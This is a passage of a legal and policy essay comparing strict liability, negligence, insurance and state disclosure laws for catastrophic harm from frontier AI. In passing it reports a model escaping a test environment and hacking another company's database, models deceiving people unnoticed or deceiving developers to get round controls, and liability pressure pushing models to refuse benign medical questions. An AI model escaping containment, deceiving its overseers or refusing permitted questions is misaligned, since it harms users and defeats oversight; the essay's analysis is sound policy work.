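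How often the same precautions prevent both small accidents and catastrophes will vary with the danger. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into the database of another company, Hugging Face. Stronger containment would presumably reduce the chance of both a repeat and something much worse. By contrast, a filter that blocks crude requests for poison recipes might prevent some small poisonings but do little to stop a trained virologist who asks for help in innocent-looking steps. Training a model not to deceive people in ways they notice could remove the small accidents but leave a model that deceives them unnoticed. Weil sees no strong reason to think such mismatches are likely, but this is a guess, because there have been no AI catastrophes from which to estimate an elasticity.

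Juries would also need a figure for N. Weil suggests that experts list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, test whether it is capable of each and how likely it would be to do it, and add up the expected harm. He points out that regulators must also estimate the risk, at least implicitly, and must do so before a failure has revealed anything. Hindsight helps juries less than this suggests, because under his formula they must judge the risk by what the developer could have known beforehand. Experts can use the accident to decide what to examine, but it shouldn't raise their estimate.

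A mistaken estimate also does more damage under Weil's plan than under a safety rule. If the jury overestimates the disaster risk tenfold, the $10 billion award becomes $100 billion and bankrupts the company. If a regulator orders a $100 million precaution that it values at $500 million, the precaution is still worth its cost even if that estimate is five times too high. Juries' errors might partly cancel out over many cases, but a frontier developer may not survive many cases of this size.

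### Why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that AI developers capture only part of the benefit their models create. If they must pay for all the harm, they will hold back products that would benefit the public on balance. He gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would pay for the theft, although it had done nothing wrong and would earn nothing extra from the thousands of other students who wrote useful software.

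The same problem affects individual answers. People ask chatbots how much of a common medicine is safe to take, and a few of them intend to harm themselves. A developer that must pay for every misuse has good reason to make its model refuse such questions, but it can let the model answer them if it must pay only when the answer was unjustified.

Weil responds that government should reward AI's wider benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes, and that Congress already spends billions on these. He argues that an activity's benefits do not entitle the people who carry it out to impose its dangers on others. Ramakrishnan correctly replies that a subsidy for the company as a whole would not change its decision about the medicine question, because the company would still avoid the lawsuit by refusing to answer and would receive the subsidy either way. Only a payment for each useful answer would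 change that decision, and no agency could run such a scheme.

The objection is weaker for the capabilities that matter most in a catastrophe. Few people lose much when a model refuses to design a virus, so strict liability could be confined to such capabilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that a court could draw the line. If an autonomous attack on a power grid counts as abnormally dangerous, it is unclear whether finding flaws in complicated software, or in simple software, also does. He thinks the only sensible test is to weigh each capability's risk against its benefits, which negligence law already does. Once attackers everywhere have powerful hacking tools, releasing another one might even help defenders more than attackers.

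Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability would also raise the total cost of insurance by duplicating cover that people already have. The people it protects would be worse off unless the gain in safety exceeded the extra cost. Geistfeld leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, so judges may well hear this argument.

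### What a claimant would have to prove

Negligence law can deter developers only if injured people can win their cases. Weil doubts that they can when a model does something nobody could have predicted or prevented. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil writes that in such cases "negligence doctrine has no purchase", because no court could name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take.

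Ramakrishnan thinks this misreads the law, since releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended itself by calling its model's behaviour unpredictable. OpenAI, facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said instead that it had tested thoroughly. A company that told a jury it had released a model with no way to control it would risk punitive damages.

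Causation is another obstacle. Suppose a developer skips a month of safety tests and its model later gives someone advice that injures them. The claimant must prove that the company should have done the tests, that they would have revealed the fault, and that the company would then have fixed it or held the model back. Weil argues that such proof will often be impossible because AI systems are so opaque, and that strict liability would avoid the problem.

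But American courts have often relaxed this requirement. When a manufacturer fails to print a warning, many judges presume that the customer would have heeded one. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor may have been overboard for more than five hours before anyone missed him, and the captain did not turn back to search. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court still made the shipowner pay in full. Ramakrishnan expects judges to be similarly generous towards people injured by a careless AI developer. He also suggests, more tentatively, that they might be less generous under strict liability, because claimants would have less reason to present evidence of carelessness.

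Neither rule helps a victim who never learns that AI was involved, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*.

Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" to make carelessness easier to prove. A malfunction might mean conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or conduct that violates a clear public expectation of safety. If a chatbot urges a teenager to kill himself, for example, the family's lawyer could show the jury the conversation and rest the case, and the jury could infer that the developer had been careless without hearing from an expert. Courts already allow such an inference when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. In a stronger version of the doctrine, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

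The doctrine would be useful because expert witnesses may be hard to find. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them, may still own shares in those companies, or need their permission to study the models. Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional injuries. Under current law, a consumer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent may have no claim against its developer, however careless the developer was.

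These changes would bring negligence close to strict liability when a model misbehaves on its own. The two scholars disagree much more about misuse, because a model that helps a terrorist while working as designed has not obviously malfunctioned.

### When the company cannot pay

Ramakrishnan agrees with Shavell that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence, because a company that takes enough care can escape liability. He adds that the company's lawyers can tell its managers that good safety practice might save the firm, an argument they could not make under strict liability.

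He illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion of assets, could cause $200 billion of harm, and can choose between three safety regimes. The first three columns below are his figures, with each cost treated as a total, and the others are calculated from them.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost to the company if it is always liable | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
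| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic regime because it costs the least. If courts accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the company can avoid liability for $50 million, so it chooses that regime. Negligence has then halved the risk, as Ramakrishnan predicts. But if courts insist on the comprehensive regime, which is best for society, avoiding liability would cost $200 million, so the company would spend $10 million on the basic regime and risk liability. It would choose the comprehensive regime only if it had more than $30 billion in assets. Negligence therefore helps, but companies may take less care when courts require the level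 that is best for society than when they require a lower one.

Ramakrishnan uses strict liability limited to compensation as the comparison, and Weil's punitive damages are meant to cover the shortfall. Punitive damages would be hard to make work here too. With no safety regime, the developer imposes an expected loss of $4 billion and has only $5 billion, so it could pay the correct award only if a warning accident were at least 80 per cent likely.

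Large awards can also encourage recklessness. A developer facing a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, and might rush out a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan calls this a gamble for resurrection. A $10 billion award meant to make a company more careful could make it less careful if the company has $11 billion.

### What companies might prefer not to know

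Ramakrishnan's most serious objection is that under every kind of liability, including the negligence he favours, a company that investigates the dangers of its product creates evidence for the people who will sue it. The results can help them prove that the product caused their injury, and can show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Scholars have long made this complaint about lawsuits over toxic chemicals. It matters more for AI because most of the people and equipment needed to understand the risks are inside the companies.

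The same fear can affect how a company releases a model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers has records that may show who used it for a cyberattack. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run a copy, and victims may never prove which model the attacker used. Publishing may be more dangerous, but it makes a successful lawsuit less likely. A jury could hold that choice against the developer under negligence, but the choice itself would not matter under strict liability.

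Weil's formula would make the problem worse in one respect. An internal test showing that the disaster risk was 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100,000 would raise the award in the example from $10 billion to $100 billion. Weil tries to prevent wilful ignorance by counting information the developer "reasonably should have had". That works for well-known dangers, but a jury can hardly say that a company should have discovered a danger that no one else has discovered.

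It isn't clear how strongly liability discourages companies from investigating the risks of their own products. OpenAI used its testing as a defence in the suicide case, so investigation can help a company in court as well as hurt it. In February 2025, before California passed its law on frontier AI transparency, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. A company driven mainly by fear of litigation would not have published that. But outsiders can't tell how many tests a company decided not to run.

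Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could try to repair the incentive with extra damages for developers that fail to look for harm and disclose it, or that do not employ independent evaluators. Directors and officers could also be personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had used no such evaluators. He doubts this would be enough, because the penalties would still come only after somebody had been hurt and had won in court. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must empower officials or independent experts to check that they do so before any harm occurs.

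### Gap-filler or centrepiece?

Ramakrishnan had taken a milder position in May 2024, when he, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law could fill the gap until Congress or the states regulated frontier AI properly, and could support the regulators afterwards. They valued tort law because courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and because many judges in many states are harder for an industry to capture than one agency. But they thought it was too slow, too dependent on proof of causation and too weak against very large harms to replace regulation.

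In a reply that August, Weil argued that liability should be the centrepiece and regulation should fill the gaps it leaves. Regulators can make companies adopt known safety practices, he argued, but only the prospect of paying for whatever goes wrong gives companies a reason to keep looking for better ones. He also rejected the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability as a model for AI, because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe and regulators can write those practices into rules, but no such rulebook exists for AI.

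The two positions are closer than their labels suggest. Weil accepts that regulation may have to deal with election interference, foreign hackers and the spread of openly published models. He adds in *The Limits of Liability* (2024) that the threat of damages would do little to restrain governments or nationalized laboratories. He also admits that his insurance requirement is partly ex ante regulation. Someone would have to decide which capabilities are dangerous, set the amount of coverage and stop uninsured companies from deploying their models, which is much of what a licensing agency does.

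Most of the remaining disputes are factual. Courts will eventually show whether a jury may treat releasing an unpredictable model as negligent, and how much proof of causation judges demand. Researchers could, in principle, find out how much useful behaviour developers suppress, and how many safety tests they avoid, for fear of lawsuits. Weil's plan depends most on whether disasters usually follow smaller accidents, which is also a factual question.

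The disagreement about values is over who should bear the loss when a careful company hurts somebody. Weil would make the company pay, because it created the risk. Ramakrishnan would leave some injured people without compensation so that everyone else can keep a useful technology. But he would not impose extra costs of proof on people with good claims merely so that the public can learn more from their lawsuits. This dispute is mainly about ordinary injuries. For catastrophes, Ramakrishnan thinks preventing enormous harm may matter far more than fairness between the parties, and Weil's formula rests on the same priority.

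Weil and Ramakrishnan come closest to agreeing about disasters that would happen without warning. In a comment on his own proposal, Weil accepted that liability is unlikely to deter these sufficiently, and said he was not sure any politically viable policy would reduce the risk by much. The legal duty to investigate that Ramakrishnan wants would at least not depend on an accident happening first, but inspectors would still have to recognize a dangerous model that had never done anything wrong.

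## Can insurance, certification or self-regulation carry the risk?

Insurers, as well as civil servants, can look for danger in a frontier model. An insurer that covers a developer's accidents has its own money at stake, and it can require precautions before anyone gets hurt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when this pressure makes an industry safer. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and could profit from compulsory insurance, although he says it did not fund the research.

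### How an insurer regulates

An insurer can set prices, turn customers away, leave part of every loss with the customer, send inspectors, and require particular precautions as a condition of cover. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and adjusts each station's premium based on what the inspectors find. Insurers also grew nervous about cyberattacks in the 2010s, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits this with making multi-factor authentication common, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

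Excluding a danger from a policy is a blunter tool. The customer then bears the risk alone and has a reason to avoid it, but only up to the value of its own assets. Trout is nearly certain that developers' existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The economy is therefore largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

Insurance makes an industry safer only if the insurer's pressure to reduce risk outweighs the moral hazard that cover creates. In the pollution studies Trout reviews, cover for small, frequent leaks sometimes made matters worse, while cover for rare, large spills reduced harm. One likely reason is that insurers concentrate on their biggest exposures. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention.

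An insurer wants fewer claims, which doesn't always mean less harm. Helping customers avoid blame may be cheaper than helping them avoid accidents. Under negligence, a single insurer covering a whole industry might even resist safety research, because better methods would raise the standard courts expect of its customers. Trout therefore thinks insurance works better with strict liability, which counts against Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence.

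All of this depends on liability. Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) criticize the group for suggesting that insurance without liability would make companies bear the costs they cause. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the frontier AI law California passed in September 2025 does not focus on liability and limits financial penalties to $1 million. A fine of that size is too small for any insurer to send a team of engineers to prevent it.

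### What could an insurer correct?

Trout argues that insurance can improve safety only where something already distorts a company's decisions. His examples include customers' ignorance, fear of insolvency, hopes of a government rescue, and managers who will have left before a rare disaster happens. He finds five distortions especially relevant to frontier AI.

| Distortion | How it affects frontier developers | What an insurer might change |
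|---|---|---|
| Limited assets | Some start-ups could not pay for a large accident | Premiums make them pay in advance |
| A race for market share | Work on rare dangers takes money and time from the race | Minimum precautions apply to all competitors |
| Research that rivals can copy | The company that pays for safety research gets only part of the benefit | One insurer for the whole industry funds research and shares it |
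| A shared reputation | One company's disaster could ruin public trust in all of them | The insurer holds every company to a common standard |
| Overconfidence | The founders who most underestimate the danger may build fastest | Somebody less optimistic sets the price |

Trout argues that developers neglect rare dangers, citing reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband the team that studied how to control superhuman systems. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. This is decent evidence of neglect, but it doesn't show that an insurer would do better.

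Trout was surprised to conclude that limited assets were not the main problem. He asked whether developers could survive a $20 billion bill, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could. Several start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise more capital. He also doubted that Sam Altman would behave very differently if OpenAI had to hold $20 billion in cash.

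That conclusion depends on the size of the damages. A $1 trillion disaster would exceed the net assets of every company he considers, so the judgment-proof problem would return. An insurer with $20 billion at stake would have the same problem.

### The American nuclear system

Nuclear power is the best available test of whether insurance can carry the risk, because governments have for decades required operators to insure against rare disasters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts under the Price-Anderson Act as of July 2025.

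| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | Private insurers, for the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Shared layer | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 per cent more | About $750 million |
| Anything further | Congress decides whether to provide relief | No fixed amount |

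The primary layer is cheap, at about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor, or 0.2 per cent of the sum insured. It also worked when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Insurers had $140 million of cover available and quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, though the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

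Under the shared layer, reactor owners promise to pay after an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this as industry self-insurance and notes that every large reactor owes an equal share of the excess. Because the owner of the best-run reactor pays as much as the owner of the worst, the arrangement does not reward an owner for being careful, but it does give each owner a reason to worry about how safely the others run their reactors.

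The nuclear industry also inspects itself. Operators insure their plants through a mutual insurer they own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that when a utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute once passed them to the company's board and the NRC, which led to the dismissal of the utility's two top executives.

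That episode supports the case for private inspection, but it also shows how much such inspection can depend on a public regulator. Trout himself attributes the institute's success partly to the constant threat of government action, along with peer pressure and fragile public trust. An AI insurer would be weaker if it had no capable agency to warn.

European countries also combine private and public money. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, has three layers of funding: at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

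### What happened after Fukushima

Japan is one of the few countries to choose unlimited liability for nuclear operators, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019). The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was therefore responsible for all the compensation after the reactor meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011.

TEPCO had paid about ¥11.55 trillion in compensation for nuclear damage by 25 April 2025, according to its *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025). About ¥7.4 trillion went to businesses and most of the rest to individuals. The figures include some decontamination costs.

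Almost none of this compensation was TEPCO's own money. TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) reports that by 23 July 2026 the company had received about ¥11.55 trillion in grants from a public corporation that the government created to support it, and ¥188.9 billion under an indemnity contract with the government. TEPCO was making its 171st request for funding because compensation was about to exceed everything it had received. TEPCO calls the money grants, but The Japan Times (2018) reported that the government had issued ¥13.5 trillion of bonds for interest-free loans to the company.

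Unlimited liability made TEPCO responsible for every claim, but the state supplied the cash, and the company is still listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. If investors in an AI company expect similar treatment, unlimited liability will be much less frightening to them than it sounds.

At an exchange rate of ¥150 to the dollar, TEPCO has received about $78 billion for compensation, nearly five times what all the American layers of coverage could pay before Congress stepped in. The American system is clearer about who pays first and makes the rest of the industry contribute, but an accident on that scale would also leave most of the bill to the government or the victims.

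### Trout's plan for AI

Trout would adapt the nuclear model to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Frontier developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for them, so victims could sue only the developer, not a business that had used the model. That liability would be capped, and every frontier developer would have to carry insurance.

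Exclusive liability prevents several insurers from having to set money aside for the same accident. Even without a legal ceiling on liability, bankruptcy limits how much a developer can lose. If the legal ceiling is well above the company's assets and insurance covers the difference, the company and its insurer together have more at stake than the company would alone. Trout thinks a ceiling far above $200 billion would not make companies more careful and would only reduce their activity.

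In the earlier example, a precaution that cost $100 million a year and halved the risk of a $1 trillion disaster also happened to become worth buying under strict liability once the company could pay $200 billion. But the company has only $50 billion, and commercial insurers could add perhaps $20 billion, so someone else would have to cover the remaining $130 billion. Trout suggests that the government insure what the market can't and charge a premium based on risk. Officials would then have to estimate how dangerous each model was, which private insurance was supposed to do for them.

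In his 2025 article, he proposes that the compulsory policy apply only to a few frontier developers and cover at least about $2 billion. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent, as the largest technology companies otherwise would.

The market would not supply such a policy on its own. From his conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few would offer cover of some hundreds of millions of dollars, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured, roughly 30 to 45 times the nuclear rate. He expects the supply to fail above $500 million. He therefore proposes that legislators encourage developers to form their own mutual insurer, and threaten to make the insurance industry create a joint one if they refuse. Either insurer would probably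 be a monopoly. Although the plan uses private inspectors, it would need a great deal of government intervention to start.

Insurers would also have to judge the risk. They have coped fairly well with known dangers they could not measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents, but failed badly with dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures during the Covid-19 pandemic. Trout accepts a warning from Schwarcz and Wolff, based on cyber insurance, that insurers will struggle to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. He replies that insurers could still base premiums on the scale of a company's operations, which would at least discourage excessive deployment, and that a government agency would face the same difficulty.

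Capped policies also give insurers little reason to reward expensive precautions. An insurer that has promised $2 billion loses the same amount whether the disaster costs $2 billion or $1 trillion. If a company spends $100 million on a precaution that halves a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the insurer saves only $1 million a year on average. High premiums could help. If insurers charged 10 per cent of the cover because they could not tell how dangerous a model was, the policy would cost $200 million a year, and a developer that persuaded them to halve the price would recover the whole cost of the precaution.

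Insurance of this kind seems most useful for accidents costing a few billion dollars, and for making optimistic founders listen to someone more cautious. It is a much weaker defence against a trillion-dollar disaster. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that there would also be disputes over what counts as an insurable event. A near-catastrophe caused by a model is much harder to define than a reactor leak.

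### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes another way to put more money at stake. If one frontier company causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, the others would cover the rest. This resembles the shared nuclear layer, except that the riskiest companies would owe the most. Friedman models the proposal on American guaranty associations, through which insurers cover a failed competitor's obligations.

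Suppose five developers each have $50 billion, and one of them could cause the $1 trillion disaster. Under shared liability all five would lose everything, so the industry has $250 billion at stake. The $100 million precaution is now worth buying because it saves the five companies a total of $125 million a year. The company with the dangerous model still saves only $25 million, so it won't buy the precaution by itself. But if its four rivals each contributed $20 million, all five companies would pay $20 million to save $25 million each.

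This gives rivals a reason to watch one another. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices, pay for outside audits, share tools for controlling models, and perhaps form a mutual insurer with better terms for safer members. He thinks antitrust law would probably allow genuine cooperation on safety, but he would write an exemption into the statute to remove doubt. Such agreements are possible with only a handful of companies, though each would prefer the others to pay.

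Under the plan, a company that found evidence of a rival's carelessness before an accident would want to speak up, at least in private. After an accident, it might keep quiet, because it would have to help pay if a court saw the evidence. A good version of the plan would therefore require companies to report what they find to somebody outside the industry.

Friedman suggests calculating each company's share from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, but these mostly reflect how big a company is. A careful developer and a careless one of equal size would owe the same amount, so the formula alone would not reward care.

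Friedman would normally make the responsible company use up its own assets before anyone else paid, so that it could not take risks with its rivals' money. He allows exceptions, for example if the company was close to an important safety breakthrough. A larger problem is that a disaster could now bankrupt five companies instead of one. A government that might let one developer fail would find it much harder to let the whole industry fail, and the companies would know this.

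### Ball's private certifiers

Ball would exempt developers from liability for their customers' misuse in exchange for accepting inspection. A government commission would license private certifiers, and developers could choose one and accept its standards and yearly audits. Certified developers would still be liable for their own conduct, for example if a model escaped during testing and defrauded people. They would lose the exemption if they acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

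Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. A fraud victim can't sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a phone, and Ball thinks AI, which has even more uses, needs similar protection. The comparison works for ordinary fraud but less well for biological weapons, because an AI model, unlike a telephone, could provide instructions for making them and can be trained not to.

The strongest objection to the plan is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier, and certifiers would lower their standards to win customers. There are so few frontier developers that losing a single client could ruin a certifier. Ball replies that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would strip all its clients of protection, so a careful developer would avoid a certifier that attracted careless ones.

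This would probably discourage the worst certifiers, but the penalty may be too severe to use. If most of the industry relied on one certifier, revoking its licence would expose careful developers to liability along with careless ones, and the commission would face strong pressure not to do it. Revocation is also likely to come after the harm, when victims may already have lost their claims. The commission's threats would be more credible if it could fine a certifier or suspend individual clients.

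Ball offers a variation better suited to catastrophic risk, in which the immunity could cover only smaller harms, such as those below $500 million of property damage or a set number of deaths. Above that threshold, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise, or the developer could lose the protection.

Without such a limit, Ball's plan would undercut Trout's. Both plans leave the developer liable if its own model escapes. But Trout wants insurers to cover biological attacks, which would often begin with a customer's misuse. A developer immune from claims over that misuse would have much less liability to insure.

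### Can companies restrain themselves?

Developers can act on a danger as soon as they find it, without waiting for a legislature or a court. But Friedman explains that a company that moves money and computing power from new abilities to safety may lose ground to rivals that do not. He quotes Elon Musk, who said he stopped holding back on AI and humanoid robots because "it's happening whether I do it or not". Any developer that expects its rivals to carry on could make the same convenient excuse.

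Competition weakens only some kinds of care. Trout notes that a company that stopped its models from inventing facts would win customers, so developers have good reason to work on that problem without being told to. They have less commercial reason to prevent a disaster that has never happened, because doing so would attract few customers. The rushed safety tests he cites checked for dangerous capabilities and were supposed to give early warning of a catastrophe, yet developers ran some of them only after releasing the model. Those reports date from 2024 and 2025, and practice may have improved since.

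Self-regulation has worked better in the nuclear industry partly because operators cannot easily opt out. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for each reactor site to pay for cleaning up after an accident, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited currently provides it. That insurer's members must belong to the industry's institute, so an operator that left would risk losing the insurance it legally needs. No operator can disband the institute, either. A promise that an AI developer makes to itself has no such backing, and OpenAI could disband its own safety team.

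A compulsory mutual insurer like the one Trout proposes could supply that backing by covering only members of an inspection body. He accepts that private regulation might then work so well that governments neglect their own expertise. He replies that private bodies can also try out rules that governments later adopt, as when insurers lobbied for airbags in cars. But a private body that relies on the threat of government action would lose some of its power if officials no longer knew enough to act.

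## How does the United States divide the work between courts and regulators?

The United States has no general federal statute on the safety of frontier models. Three states have passed laws that make developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, and California nearly enacted a stricter law in 2024. People injured by AI systems rely mostly on ordinary tort law.

### From a duty of care to a duty to disclose

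California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

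Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also asked three experts for advice. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill but recommended "trust but verify". Companies would publish more about their models and report harmful incidents, and whistleblowers and outside evaluators would get legal protection.

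Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the same law. SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, once there were enough AI auditors to do them, but the final law requires none. A later California Legislature analysis says lawmakers also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, let companies keep risk assessments of internally used models out of public view, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

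The larger change was in who decides how much risk is acceptable. SB 1047 would have let a court find that a developer had accepted too much risk, whereas SB 53 lets the developer decide for itself but requires it to publish its decision and abide by it.

### What the three state laws require

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's model. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and impose their main duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York originally defined large developers by computing power, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that lawmakers switched to California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

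California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. Illinois copied this definition. It covers much more than losses too large for any company to compensate, since a company with $50 billion could easily pay for $1 billion of damage.

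A large developer in California must publish a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds and protects its models from theft. Whenever it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. Normally every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

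| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
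| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

New York gives officials the most freedom to add to these duties. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law omits the audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

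The reporting duty in California and Illinois would miss many near misses, which are among the most useful things a regulator could learn about. A model's escape from control counts as a critical safety incident if it kills or injures somebody, or if a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. If neither happens, the developer must report the escape only if the model deceived the developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

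Ball complained that compute thresholds missed reasoning models. California and Illinois have since improved the definition of a frontier model by counting the computing used in later training as well as in the original run. A developer that reaches the frontier with less computing would still fall outside the definition, so from 2027 California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change it.

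Illinois comes closest to checking what companies say. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), auditors can see unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the developer, and cannot be paid according to their findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Developers also choose and pay their auditors. Critics see the same weakness in Ball's certifiers, though in Illinois a favourable report gives the developer no immunity from lawsuits.

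Victims cannot sue under these laws. Illinois's law expressly rules this out, California leaves its penalties to the attorney general, and Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that New York's original text also gave individuals no right to sue. But California and Illinois both preserve existing legal remedies, so a victim can still bring an ordinary tort claim. A company's published framework could help the victim prove carelessness, for example if the company promised to test for a danger and then skipped the test.

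Without tort law, the deterrent would be very small. The smallest death toll that these definitions treat as catastrophic is 51 people, a loss of about $510 million if each life is valued at $10 million. The maximum penalty for a company's first failure to report such an event is $1 million.

### The federal order against state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the order does not itself override any state law. That would require further action by an agency or a court.

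It has not stopped states from legislating. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act days later and its final version in March 2026, and Illinois enacted its own law that summer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar laws have created a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in all three states. This weakens the common argument that state laws should be overridden because they subject companies to confusingly different rules, although the deadlines and audit duties still differ.

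Congress could block state AI laws, which the order cannot do. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft bill that a Republican and a Democrat in the House released in June 2026. The bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also prohibit states, for three years, from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That ban would probably suspend much of the three state laws. Its effect on tort claims is less clear, because product liability law applies to products generally and does not target AI.

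### What courts have decided about chatbots

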